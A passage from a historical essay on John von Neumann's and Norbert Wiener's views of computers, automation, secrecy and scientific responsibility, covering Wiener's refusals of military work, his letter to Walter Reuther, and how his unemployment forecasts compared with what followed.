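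In the lecture, von Neumann observed that living organisms often keep working when a part fails, whereas engineers want to find every fault in a computer at once. He thought the engineers' caution came from ignorance of how errors spread in complicated machines. He was thinking about reliability, and the lecture contains no policy on when people should intervene. An engineer could still conclude from it that a better machine should correct more of its own mistakes, and perhaps that its operators would have less reason to interrupt it.

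In May 1946 he had already told the navy, which was helping to pay for his computer, that the "ability of the machine to modify its own orders" made programming difficult. For example, a program can add fifty numbers stored in locations 100 to 149 by using one instruction that adds the number in location 100, then raising the location in that instruction by one after each addition. If the programmer makes a mistake in the change, the machine may read the wrong location even though the original instruction looks correct. But this is much simpler than a learning machine, which changes its own rules based on past results, because the programmer has planned every change.

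In a short 1949 note on high-speed computing, which The Science Bookstore's *History of the Future* (2011) reproduces, von Neumann discussed the fear that fast computers would "do themselves out of business" because people could not plan and code problems quickly enough. This was almost the reverse of the fear that a machine would escape its operators. He thought that people would use the speed on larger problems, and in 1955 he argued that they had used the speed of earlier inventions in much the same way.

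### Testimony and letters

In April 1954 von Neumann testified for Oppenheimer before an Atomic Energy Commission board that was deciding whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance. The two men had disagreed about building the hydrogen bomb. *Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson, 2012) quotes von Neumann as telling the board that the wartime scientists had been "little children" when they suddenly had to deal with something that could blow up the world, and that they had to make up "our code of conduct as we went along".

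This statement is recorded in the board's transcript, so it is much firmer evidence than a friend's memory. It resembles his later call for small correct decisions, but here he was excusing past conduct, and the subject was nuclear secrecy. His testimony is also slight evidence against the idea that he was enthusiastic about surveillance, since the government had watched Oppenheimer for years and von Neumann asked the board to judge Oppenheimer leniently.

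In early 1955, the Senate held a hearing on von Neumann's appointment to the commission. Biographers usually quote his remark there that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people. The remark describes his politics frankly but has no bearing on whether a computer needs a licence or an operator.

He then had very little time to make policy. He took office on 15 March 1955, and Klára recalled that he collapsed on 9 July. Doctors soon found cancer. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, remembered him as extremely effective until late autumn. The famous essay appeared during the few months when he was both a commissioner and apparently healthy.

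Von Neumann's letters show some unease about weapons. He arrived at Los Alamos on 21 September 1943 and described it to Klára the next day. *Los Alamos*, a Norwegian web page that reproduces part of George Dyson's book, includes his remark that the project was worth thinking about, "although one should probably not sell one's soul to it". He added that "computers" were in demand there. In 1943 the word usually meant people who did calculations, so this is not an early comment on automation.

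In another letter, attached to a proposal for weather research, he wrote that the most conspicuous weather comes from unstable situations that people could control, or at least direct, with practical amounts of energy. Such a situation is like a ball balanced on a ridge, where a light push decides which valley it rolls into. Moving the ball from the bottom of one valley to another would take more energy. If a computer can find these unstable situations in the atmosphere, a government may be able to steer a storm. It would need good forecasts and a little energy, but would not have to watch or direct the population.

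### Klára von Neumann's account of a night in 1945

Von Neumann's wife, Klára, remembered that he woke one night early in 1945, exhausted, and talked about the bomb. She described this in an unfinished memoir written after his death, which George Dyson later quoted in *Turing's Cathedral*. Von Neumann called what they were creating "a monster whose influence is going to change history", but he thought it impossible not to finish it. Spinney's short version for The Economist, *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021), adds von Neumann's prediction that the new energy source would make scientists both the most hated and the most wanted citizens of any country. He then told Klára that the computer would one day be even more important, and potentially even more dangerous.

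If the account is accurate, von Neumann feared computers before he had built one. Klára died in November 1963, so she wrote it down twelve to eighteen years after the event. By then the hydrogen bomb was widely known and computers had become a large industry. People tend to remember a prediction as clearer than it was once it has come true.

The sources also conflict about where the conversation took place. Spinney's summary suggests it was at Los Alamos, but Engelsberg Ideas' *Klára Dán* describes Klára's arrival there after a cable von Neumann sent on 15 December 1945. The chronology in the Library of Congress' guide to the couple's documents, *John Von Neumann and Klára Dán Von Neumann Papers*, has her running a statistical computing group in Princeton from 1943 to 1945. Von Neumann therefore probably spoke at home, after a trip.

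Engelsberg Ideas adds that the secrecy around his life lifted only when the war ended. If so, either he broke the rules that night by talking about the bomb, or Klára combined a wartime conversation with a later one. Both are quite possible, and his 1943 letter shows that he did tell her a little about his work.

Klára understood computers far better than most scientists' spouses, but she learned most of what she knew about them after the night she described. From 1947 she turned the physics of nuclear explosions into programs for ENIAC and ran them. According to Scientific American's *Lost Women of Science Podcast, Season 2, Episode 4*, the first program, which ran in April and May 1948, was probably the first modern-style code executed on any computer.

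The account is reasonable evidence that von Neumann sometimes worried about computers in private. The word "dangerous" comes from Spinney's paraphrase, not from a quotation, and the paraphrase does not specify the danger. Von Neumann may have meant machines that escaped their operators' control, better bombs, or governments too confident in their calculations. The story includes no remedy, apart from the view that the scientists had to finish what they had started.

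### Ulam's report of a "singularity"

Ulam, who had known von Neumann for more than twenty years, described one of their conversations in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society (Ulam, 1958). It "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

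In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves extremely irregularly. The function e^(1/x) has one at x = 0. It is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 but less than 0.0001 at x = −0.1, and you cannot infer a sensible value at zero from these nearby points. On the next page Ulam described von Neumann's political forecasts as a sort of "analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Nobody can extend a function to an essential singularity this way, so the comparison suggests a limit to prediction, not necessarily a catastrophe.

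Ulam did not put the sentence in quotation marks, although he had quoted von Neumann directly just before it. He gave no date, and he did not attribute the word "singularity" to either of them. Von Neumann may have used the word, or Ulam may have chosen it to summarise what they both said.

The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show how the sentence about the singularity reached print. Ulam sent Oppenheimer a draft on 30 December 1957, apologising that he had written it in haste. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he would not change a word. Ulam changed several words and added a story about Civil War battlefields, but he left that sentence unchanged, evidently having no second thoughts about it. This does not show whether he remembered the conversation correctly, and Oppenheimer did not claim to have heard it.

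Later writers have left out the uncertainty. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* presents Ulam's words as a warning that von Neumann gave in the 1950s. *A really interesting twitter thread* (2025) goes further, claiming that von Neumann noticed that people think linearly while technology grows exponentially, and that he used "singularity" to name the point where the two curves would cross. Ulam did not report this. The mathematics is also wrong, because an exponential curve is finite at every moment and has no singularity where it crosses a straight line.

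Ulam's sentence is about technology in general. It does not mention computers, let alone machines more intelligent than people, and it includes no proposal to control anything.

### The remark about bombing

Life published Clay Blair's obituary of von Neumann, *Passing of a Great Mind*, on 25 February 1957, seventeen days after his death. Blair reported that von Neumann had favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. According to Blair, he was saying in 1950 that if others proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one.

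The exact words are doubtful. Blair wrote about seven years after the supposed remark and named nobody who heard it. The remark sounds like witty dinner conversation, and friends may have improved it in retelling.

Ulam's memoir independently supports part of this account of von Neumann's attitude, which makes it more credible. He wrote that after the war von Neumann had thought an almost immediate calamity extremely likely, and that he was glad this had proved wrong. Although the memoir is full of praise for von Neumann, Ulam suggested that his friend had relied too much on a formal, game-theoretic view of history.

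A simple calculation, which is not von Neumann's own, shows how a pessimistic forecast can lead to a preventive war. Suppose that a war now would kill 10 million people and a war later, when both sides have many bombs, would kill 40 million. On these figures alone, attacking now would kill fewer people on average if the chance of the later war is above one in four. Someone who thinks the later war is nearly certain will therefore want to attack, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten will not. The conclusion depends mainly on the forecast, and Ulam reported that von Neumann's forecast was mistaken.

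The idea of preventive war also had opponents close to von Neumann. When the Institute for Advanced Study discussed a proposal for a nuclear laboratory after the war, the minutes recorded Albert Einstein's fear that such projects would encourage "preventive" wars. The minutes are good evidence of Einstein's view but do not show what von Neumann said.

If Blair was right, von Neumann was once willing to use extreme force to stop a rival from becoming dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the patience he recommended in 1955. He may have changed his mind, since the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953 and a preventive war had become much less likely to succeed. But the remark is about a hostile state with atomic bombs and should not be read as a policy for automation.

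### No known call for surveillance

None of this material contains a first-hand statement by von Neumann that advanced automation requires surveillance or the control of people, and Klára, Ulam and Blair do not mention one in their recollections. He may still have said it, since he wrote many letters and attended many closed meetings. But attributing the view to him requires a document, and no original source has come to light.

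The word "control" could make two of von Neumann's remarks seem to support the attribution. His 1955 remark linking control to communication comes from an essay's discussion of how machines regulate themselves. organism.earth's *All quotes from John von Neumann's*, a web collection, includes the remark, which on its own could sound like a plan for managing a population. George Dyson prints another line, dated 1948, as an epigraph: "the part that is unstable we are going to control". It closely matches the letter about the weather, so the weather is by far the most likely subject.

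Von Neumann's passage on a world authority could cause a similar mistake, although he doubted that rival nations would ever create one.

One second-hand remark about the control of computers suggests a quite different view. In Magyar Örökség's *Neumann János*, a Hungarian tribute, the speaker says he heard from friends that von Neumann had said the computer belongs to all humanity and not to one or a few people. The speaker took this to mean that von Neumann opposed private profit from the principle behind the computer. The wording is unreliable after so many retellings. Von Neumann's conduct partly supports the sentiment, because engineers regularly visited Princeton and took away drawings of his machine, and eight copies were complete by March 1953. But he was also a paid consultant to IBM, so he had no general objection to companies making money from computers. Even if the quotation is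 accurate, believing that everyone should be able to use an invention is not the same as proposing public control, still less surveillance.

### Heims and the moral fable

Steve Heims, a physicist who became a historian, did more than anyone else to turn these scattered facts into a contrast with Wiener. In his joint biography, *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980), he argued that each man's mathematics, temperament and politics fitted together. In Heims's account, von Neumann saw the world as a contest between calculating opponents, trusted technical progress and liked the company of powerful people. Heims plainly preferred Wiener, whom he described as caring about uncertainty and mutual dependence and judging technology by its effects on human beings.

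Freeman Dyson objected, with good reason, that Heims had written a story about an evil genius and a good one. Von Neumann's generous review of *Cybernetics*, his testimony for Oppenheimer and Wiener's own war work all fit that story badly. Heims's method is also a problem, since studying game theory does not commit a mathematician to preventive war or to the belief that all of life is a contest.

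The difference Heims described was real, however. Wiener gave up military work, while von Neumann, when he joined the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the chairmanship of a committee on intercontinental missiles and dropped his other commitments. Some colleagues disapproved at the time. Klára wrote that when von Neumann was dying, he most wanted to see Oswald Veblen, the mathematician who had helped bring him to Princeton. Veblen did not come, and she believed that he "never forgave" her husband. Scientific American's podcast links the rift to von Neumann's support for the hydrogen bomb.

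Other recollections partly support Heims. The physicist Richard Feynman said von Neumann had advised him that you need not be responsible for the world you live in, and that this had made him happy ever since. The remark was partly a joke, told decades later, but it is almost the opposite of what Wiener told scientists. Ulam, too, remembered that von Neumann admired people who could influence events. Dr. Dobb's Journal inferred a motive from such evidence, writing that von Neumann wanted to be close to power while Wiener wanted respect for his academic work, but a few anecdotes cannot establish a man's whole motive. Von Neumann's stated reason for building a computer at the Institute was that government laboratories made machines for narrow purposes and companies were tied to their old methods.

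The documents indicate that the two men acted differently, but they are much less useful for judging which was the better man. They also do not show that von Neumann ignored danger, since he wrote an essay asking whether humanity could survive.

More recent writers have tended to portray von Neumann as a prophet rather than a villain. The line under the headline of Ellenberg's article in The Free Press describes him as believing that his own technologies might doom us. A review on Bunk compares him to Cassandra, the prophetess nobody believed. The introduction to Typotex's *Válogatott írások*, a Hungarian edition of his selected writings, notes that people often talk about him as if he were a "man of the future" with some special relationship to it.

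This is also a fable, and his forecasts about computers do not support it very well. In 1948 he thought a computing machine should have about 10,000 switching elements, and that builders were unlikely to go far beyond this with the methods of the time. He also advised government and industry that a few large computers would meet the demand. By 2010 a single computer could contain a billion transistors, and ordinary people carried computers in their pockets.

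## Wiener on automatic factories, labour and the scientist's duty

Von Neumann published almost nothing about the workers whom computers might replace. Wiener took up their case in 1947 and returned to it in two books, a newspaper essay, speeches to managers and letters to a union leader. He acted on his conclusions when he refused to help a missile engineer and a large company, and when he offered his help to the unions.

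### Competing with slaves

When he wrote *Cybernetics*, Wiener no longer thought of the computer mainly as a calculator. It could take input from thermometers and photoelectric cells, and control motors by feedback. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a later reprint of several pages from the book, Wiener (1948) argued that an assembly line without workers was only a matter of effort, and thought it would take about as much engineering as radar had during the war.

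Wiener compared this change with the arrival of steam power. A steam shovel digs so cheaply that no labourer with a pick could live on a wage low enough to compete with it. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and the second would devalue the brain, at least in "its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first revolution. But the average person, he wrote, would eventually have nothing to sell that was worth buying.

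Wiener explained the economics by comparing machines with slaves. Workers who compete with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves. Using a machine involves no cruelty to it, but it also does its owner's work without a wage, so it has much the same effect on the workers who compete with it.

Suppose that in 1949 a control machine costs $50,000, lasts ten years and needs $1,000 of upkeep a year, so it costs its owner $6,000 a year. If it does the work of four people, they can keep their jobs only by accepting less than $1,500 a year each, when an American factory worker earned nearly $3,000. If the price of the machine halves, the limit falls to $875, regardless of what the workers need to live on.

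The argument holds for someone who can do only the job that the machine does. It applies to most of the population only if people who lose these jobs will not find others that machines do badly. Many labourers displaced by steam power, or their children, had moved into work that needed more judgement, such as operating machines or keeping accounts. Wiener expected the new machines to take over much of that work too. His conclusion therefore depends on how much human judgement is routine and how quickly engineers can automate it.

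In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener named some exceptions to the spread of automation. A corner grocery could not afford a control machine, and a garage did such varied work that almost every job would need a new program. Distance, weather and the variety of crops gave farm labourers some protection. He predicted a sudden and final end to demand only for purely repetitive factory labour.

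### Why Wiener did not trust the market

Wiener doubted that workers displaced by automation would find new jobs in time. The usual economic reply is that cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, and that the businesses selling those things will hire the displaced workers. But Wiener expected companies to install the machines wherever they gave an immediate profit, regardless of long-term damage. Timber and mining companies had already taken what profit they could and left the public "to pick up the pieces". An industrialist could make money quickly and get out before the crash reached him. Wiener thought that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke, and that it might ruin even the industries that had automated.

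Each company automates to save money, but its workers are also other companies' customers. Suppose ten equal firms each pay $1 million in wages, all of which the workers spend on the firms' goods. If one firm halves its wage bill, it saves $500,000 and loses only $50,000 in sales, because the other nine bear the rest of the loss. If all ten do the same, each saves $500,000 and loses $500,000 in sales, so the owners gain nothing and the workers are poorer. This assumes that prices stay the same and that the owners do not spend their savings. The effect weakens as prices fall or owners invest more.

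Wiener concluded that people should not judge the machines by the money they save. He admitted he did not know whether relieving humanity of disagreeable work would be a good thing. He wanted a society based on "human values other than buying or selling", which he thought would take a good deal of planning and struggle. But he did not say what people would live on if nobody wanted to buy their labour. His argument could support policies as different as a guaranteed income, a much shorter working week and public ownership of the machines.

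J. J. Brown and Eric Leaver, two enthusiasts for automation, made more specific proposals, which the historian David Noble describes in *Forces of Production*. They wanted managers to build factories without machine operators. They knew that mass production needs customers with wages, so they recommended large training programmes, higher pay and a working week of two or three days. They hoped that managers would adopt these measures voluntarily, but Wiener doubted that they would.

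### A lost essay and a softer edition

In 1949 The New York Times invited Wiener to describe the coming machine age. Lester Markel, its Sunday editor, disliked the first draft, so Wiener wrote another. That August the editors asked for the first draft again so they could combine the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico and decided that getting the draft out of his office would annoy too many people. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the essay in the MIT archives in December 2012. The newspaper printed long excerpts in 2013, in an article by John Markoff that BeyondTHC reproduces.

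The essay is clearer than *Cybernetics* that the danger comes from how factories value people as well as from the machines. Wiener predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines and kept valuing human beings as they already did. He also admitted that nobody could yet say in general when a machine would be a better choice than a worker. This was a large gap in his case, because the speed of automation would depend heavily on costs.

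Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950 and revised it in 1954. Heims compares the two editions in his introduction to a later reprint. In the first, Wiener called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" and attacked organisations in which all orders come from above. He built the second around the influence of statistical physics on modern thought, and some of his blunter remarks disappeared. Heims suggests that a publisher would have preferred a less political book in the year of the Oppenheimer hearing, but he also says that Wiener was busy with other projects and did not concern himself much with the revision.

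Wiener kept the comparison with slave labour in the 1954 edition. He added after the comparison that he had since attended two large meetings with business managers, that many of them understood the social dangers, and that he was no longer so thoroughly pessimistic.

One of these meetings may have been a New York dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, which Time's *Come the Revolution* describes. Wiener, the guest of honour, repeated his warning. Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, estimated that machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and that some 7.5 million workers would lose their jobs within ten years. An executive of Remington Rand, whose UNIVAC computer could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, was calmer, saying that society had always accepted new tools gradually.

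### The report Wiener would not send

Wiener's best-known refusal was to an engineer working on guided missiles, who had asked for a paper Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that organised weapons research. The engineer worked for Boeing, according to Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (2006). Wiener replied with an open letter, which The Atlantic Monthly published in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

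By custom, scientists gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this custom was no longer necessarily innocent, because the scientists who built the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone at home. Since he did not want to take part in such killing, he had to consider who received his ideas. He promised to publish nothing that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He also disliked military secrecy, and would accept censorship only if he had a say in it.

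Wiener's claim about missiles was too broad. In the 1950s the American army placed anti-aircraft missiles around cities to shoot down bombers, and his own wartime research had aimed to help gunners do the same. His objection fits long-range nuclear missiles much better.

Wiener did not expect to stop the project. The paper belonged to the government, and he admitted that the engineer could get it with enough effort, so his protest was only a matter of form. But the paper was out of print, which gave him a chance to raise the moral question. He sent the letter to other scientists so they could decide for themselves.

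Noble reports that in October 1945 Wiener told a friend he might give up research, because he knew of no way to publish without letting his inventions reach the wrong hands. He also wrote a letter of resignation to MIT's president but never sent it. After the open letter he withdrew from two professional meetings with military connections, and he later worked on artificial limbs.

James Fenwick, writing in the socialist newspaper Labor Action, praised Wiener's refusal but called it a "brave but utopian gesture". In *Pure Science* (1947), he argued that nobody can know which discoveries will become militarily useful, so a scientist who suppresses some would have to suppress them all. He asked why Wiener objected to missiles that killed civilians but not to the bombing of whole districts in an ordinary war. He also pointed out that scientists, including Einstein, had alerted the government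 to the possibility of an atomic bomb, so Wiener could not blame only the military.

The last objection is good, but the first relies on too strict a standard. Wiener did not have to predict every use of his work to refuse an engineer who had said what he was building.

### What Wiener offered Reuther

In the spring of 1949 General Electric's industrial controls department asked Wiener for advice on servomechanisms, which are motors and similar devices that correct their own movements by feedback. According to Noble, Wiener refused, and he refused again in May when another of the company's engineers invited him to lecture. But he realised that his silence would not stop others from giving the same advice.

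Wiener had already approached the unions. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a large union federation, had listened sympathetically but could do no more. In *Cybernetics* he blamed the way unions chose their officials. Most came straight from the shop floor and knew a great deal about wages and disputes, but had had no chance to study the larger threats to labour's existence. He then approached a union researcher and an official of the typographers' union, without success.

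On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW). In the letter, available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he described the technical advice he could have given a company, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer and connect it to instruments and motors. Manufacturers could mass-produce this equipment because a new program would adapt it to another industry. Wiener had no doubt that it would lead to car assembly lines without workers. He thought that under existing management the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that a critical situation would come in ten to twenty years, or perhaps within two if a war took workers into the armed forces and companies replaced them with machines.

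Wiener asked Reuther to take the danger seriously enough to form a policy, and suggested two. The union could get ahead of the corporations by taking part in making the machines, and secure the profits for an organisation working for labour's benefit. Or it could try to suppress the ideas completely. Wiener promised to support either policy without payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener said, he himself would have to look for a company with an honest and liberal labour policy, but he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

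The two suggestions differ greatly in merit. Suggesting suppression contradicted what Wiener had written two years earlier in *Cybernetics*, that nobody had the choice of suppressing these developments and that anyone who tried would only leave them to the "most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. In 1955, von Neumann argued more broadly against withholding technology.

Worker ownership is a better answer to the problem of slave labour, because machines that work without wages harm the workers who compete with them but benefit their owners. In the earlier example, the machine costs $6,000 a year and replaces four people who earned about $12,000 between them. If those four owned it, they could share $6,000 a year, or half their old wages, without working. But rival firms with similar machines would soon cut their prices, and much of this income would pass to customers. The union would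 also have needed capital and engineers that it did not have.

Reuther replied by telegram four days later, saying that he was deeply interested and asking whether Wiener could come to Detroit after the union finished negotiating with Ford (reprinted in Noble, *Progress without People*, 1995). The letters in the Walter P. Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) run from 1949 to 1952. Early in the Korean War, Wiener warned Reuther that some businessmen and officers saw military preparation as a chance to get rid of the unions for good. Triclot says the two men considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change but never formed one.

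On 23 May 1950, nine months after Wiener's letter, the UAW signed an agreement with General Motors that became known as the Treaty of Detroit. Car workers got good pay and benefits, and the union gave up trying to gain more control over production decisions, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2018). In 1955 the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* printed a report on automation by a UAW-CIO committee. Reuther wanted a programme to protect workers' purchasing power during the transition, according to *The CIO Faces Automation*, and in June 1955 Ford agreed to add to the state benefits of workers it laid off. These measures softened the effects of automation but left decisions about the machines with the companies. Nothing in the record shows that the letter caused them.

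### Whether a refusal can slow a technology

Refusal by professionals is a form of public control, but it works only if enough of them refuse. Suppose a company needs one expert, ten people could do the job, and each has an even chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand. If only two people could do it, the chance is one in four. Refusal can therefore cause a serious delay when few people have the knowledge, or when the experts have agreed to act together. Wiener told Reuther that his own ideas were "very much in the air", which suggests that other people could have supplied them.

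Events at MIT suggest that he was right. In 1952 its engineers, funded by the Air Force, demonstrated a milling machine controlled by punched tape. Wiener, one of the most famous critics of automation, worked at the same institute and could not slow the project down. He also made his mathematics easier to obtain by publishing his wartime report on prediction as a book in 1949. If that report was the paper the engineer had wanted, as seems likely, Wiener's refusal delayed Boeing by about two years at most.

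Triclot finds a contradiction in Wiener's position. Wiener held individual inventors responsible for what follows from their work, but he also believed that invention had become a collective activity, which makes it hard to see how any one inventor could be responsible. The two beliefs are compatible if responsibility does not require the power to prevent an outcome. A person can reasonably decline to help with a harmful project even though somebody else will do the work. He cannot claim that his refusal protected the victims, but Wiener did not claim this.

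Most scientists would have found it harder to refuse than he did. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* estimated that military agencies directly or indirectly subsidised most jobs in science. According to Noble, more than 90 per cent of research support at MIT itself came from the Department of Defense. Wiener was an eminent professor who could do much of his work with a pencil. Even so, the refusals badly damaged his career, finances and reputation, according to Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017). Over several years, Heims asked scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. They typically answered that he was a great mathematician but that they could not take him seriously on that subject.

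The refusals were more effective as publicity. *Time* observed that Wiener had gone within three years from being a "longhair" to being a prophet to whom hard-headed businessmen listened. He probably owed this mostly to *Cybernetics*, but turning down work from the military and General Electric made him harder to dismiss as a salesman for his own field.

### The unemployment that Wiener predicted

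Wiener told Reuther to expect a crisis between 1959 and 1969, with unemployment worse than in the depression, when it had reached about 25 per cent. This did not happen. American unemployment was 5.9 per cent in 1949, rose to nearly 7 per cent in the recessions of 1958 and 1961, and fell to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Gulick's forecast was also wrong, since American manufacturers employed roughly a tenth more people in 1960 than in 1950.

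Wiener's shorter forecast is harder to test. In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported his fear that Moscow and the new machines might together bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair" (quoted in Afflictor). Unemployment was below 3 per cent by 1953, but Wiener had in mind a world war that would take enormous numbers of workers out of the factories, and the Korean War did not do that.

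Employment held up partly because people bought more. According to Time's *Automation*, Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called the fear of automation "just plain silly" and cited the telephone industry. Between 1940 and 1950 dial telephones spread, yet the number of operators rose by 79 per cent. This can happen if, for example, new equipment cuts the labour needed for each call by 40 per cent while the number of calls triples. Employment can fall once demand grows more slowly, and telephone operators have since almost disappeared.

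Wiener was also wrong about the engineering. Computers stayed expensive for many years, and nobody made an effort on the scale of radar to automate ordinary factories. Handling parts and noticing faults proved much harder to automate than they looked, which is why car makers still employed people on their assembly lines long after 1969. *The CIO Faces Automation* noted that highly automated plants needed far fewer workers, but a larger proportion of those who remained did maintenance.

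National averages hide severe local losses. American soft-coal mines employed about 416,000 people in 1950 and about 170,000 in 1960, as machines replaced miners and customers switched to oil and gas. Many mining towns never recovered. Wiener's account of a company that takes its profit and leaves the public with the costs fits these towns quite well. Union leaders therefore had reasons to worry even in good years. Time's *Smash the Machines* noted with some surprise that George Meany called automation a curse when 70 million Americans had jobs.

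Noble argued that the unemployment had come late. In Canada the official rate averaged 2.7 per cent in the 1940s and rose every decade, to 9.3 per cent in the 1980s and about 11 per cent in the early 1990s. But these figures do not show that automation caused the rise. The first includes the war years, the last includes a deep recession, and recessions and government policy also affected the figures in between. By 2000 the rate had fallen below 7 per cent, although computers had become far more common.

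The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Critics of their earlier work, however, had attributed much of the gap to higher interest rates and over-hiring after the pandemic. In September MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A machine that speeds up one task may therefore still leave much work for people.

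## Wiener on secrecy, free communication and government by machine

Wiener did not trust owners or generals with the new machines, partly for reasons that came from cybernetics. In the last chapter of the 1948 edition of *Cybernetics*, he asked how a beehive can act as one when every nerve in it belongs to a single bee, and answered that the bees communicate. A human community, too, extends only as far as information really travels. What one member knows becomes the community's information only if it changes his behaviour in a way that others notice and act on, so a group can know less than its members do. If a miner sees that a roof is about to fall, his company does not know it, in this sense, until the report reaches somebody who can close the shaft.

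### How societies correct themselves

Wiener thought that modern society had surprisingly little homeostasis, and that small, settled communities had much more. These communities looked after the unfortunate, kept up their roads and tolerated people who had offended once or twice, because everyone had to go on living together. A man who habitually cheated his neighbours met their disapproval wherever he went, and eventually had to leave. In a large society, powerful people can escape this pressure. Their wealth protects them from hunger, privacy and anonymity protect them from public opinion, and libel laws and ownership of the press protect them from criticism. As a result, they receive little corrective feedback about how their actions affect everyone else.

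Long chains of command make this worse. In an earlier chapter Wiener calculated that if a telephone call passes through five stages of switching, each stage must work about 95 per cent of the time for three calls in four to get through. The same reasoning applies to bad news in a hierarchy, though Wiener did not use it that way. If each of five officials has an even chance of passing on an unwelcome report, only about one report in 32 reaches the top, and the missing reports make it look as if things are going well.

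The Chinese famine of 1958–61 is one example. Local officials exaggerated their harvests so much that the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the real figure was nearer 200 million. Relying on such reports, the government took grain from the villages and went on exporting it, and tens of millions of people died. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that no democracy with a fairly free press had suffered a major famine, because newspapers inform a government and embarrass it. But he also pointed out that India's free press had done far less about ordinary, long-term hunger, so free communication seems to work best against sudden disasters that make news.

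Wiener's village also has a drawback, which he acknowledged when he called its public opinion restricting and oppressing. The neighbours who keep a cheat in order by watching him also watch everyone else. Wiener did not explain how a large society could make its rulers feel public opinion without putting all its citizens under the same scrutiny.

### Who owns the press

Wiener thought control of the means of communication did more than anything else to make large societies unstable. He argued that profitable newspapers, films and radio programmes drove out less profitable ones, and that a small class of wealthy men owned what remained and naturally expressed the opinions of that class. Because the press was also a way to gain power, it attracted people who wanted power. As a result, the powerful controlled the system that should have done most to correct them.

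In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener put more weight on the cost of publishing. He wrote that almost anyone could get a hearing in some small journal fifty or a hundred and fifty years earlier. Presses, paper and news services had since become so expensive, he argued, that newspapers practised "the art of saying less and less to more and more".

Wiener gave no figures for these claims, and his own career is evidence against the strongest version of them. *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his refusal to help a missile engineer, and *Time* reported his warnings to managers. Newspaper owners compete with one another, and some are willing to publish an attack on another industry. The internet has since made publishing almost free, although a few companies now own the services through which most people find what others publish.

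Wiener offered no remedy. He compared friends who hoped that cybernetics would cure society to the mice in the fable who want to bell the cat. He pointed out that someone would have to put the bell on and then keep power from returning to the people who want it most.

### What secrecy costs

Wiener thought secrecy damaged the country that kept the secrets. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union of the early 1950s with Renaissance Venice, which had superb ambassadors to gather news but sent assassins after craftsmen who emigrated with its trade secrets. He thought the public was wrong to see information as goods that a country can own and store. Unlike gold in a vault, scientific information loses value as other people learn more, so a country is safe only if it keeps learning. He wrote that there is "no Maginot Line of the brain", referring to the French border forts that the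 German army went round in 1940.

Wiener had seen secrecy delay military research during the war. A type of integral equation that he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two other military projects. Because the projects had different levels of secrecy, nobody could pass the solution from one to another, and people had to discover it three times. He estimated the delay at six months to a year or more, and thought that an enemy would have had to make very good use of the result to do as much harm.

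This is only one case, and Wiener chose it. Britain's secret reading of German Enigma messages is an obvious case on the other side, since the Germans would have changed their machines if they had found out. Wiener did accept secrecy for short-lived messages. Orders to a small unit may be out of date in an hour or two, so it hardly matters if the enemy can break the cipher in three hours, but the officer receiving them must be able to read them in about two minutes. Even with a large battle plan, he thought, spending a whole day deciphering it might do more damage than a leak.

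Scientific secrets were hard to keep because anyone could discover the same laws of nature. Wiener considered a decade a long time to keep one, and von Neumann thought secrecy lasted perhaps five years. Von Neumann used the point to argue against bans, while Wiener used it to argue against the arms race, because if every new weapon soon reaches the enemy, each discovery creates the need for another.

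### Von Neumann's ruthless player

Wiener's criticism of game theory began as a criticism of the free market. He rejected the belief, held by many Americans, that competition between self-interested buyers and sellers would keep prices stable and benefit everybody. He argued that the market was a game of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern had analysed, and that such games usually have no stable result when there are many players.

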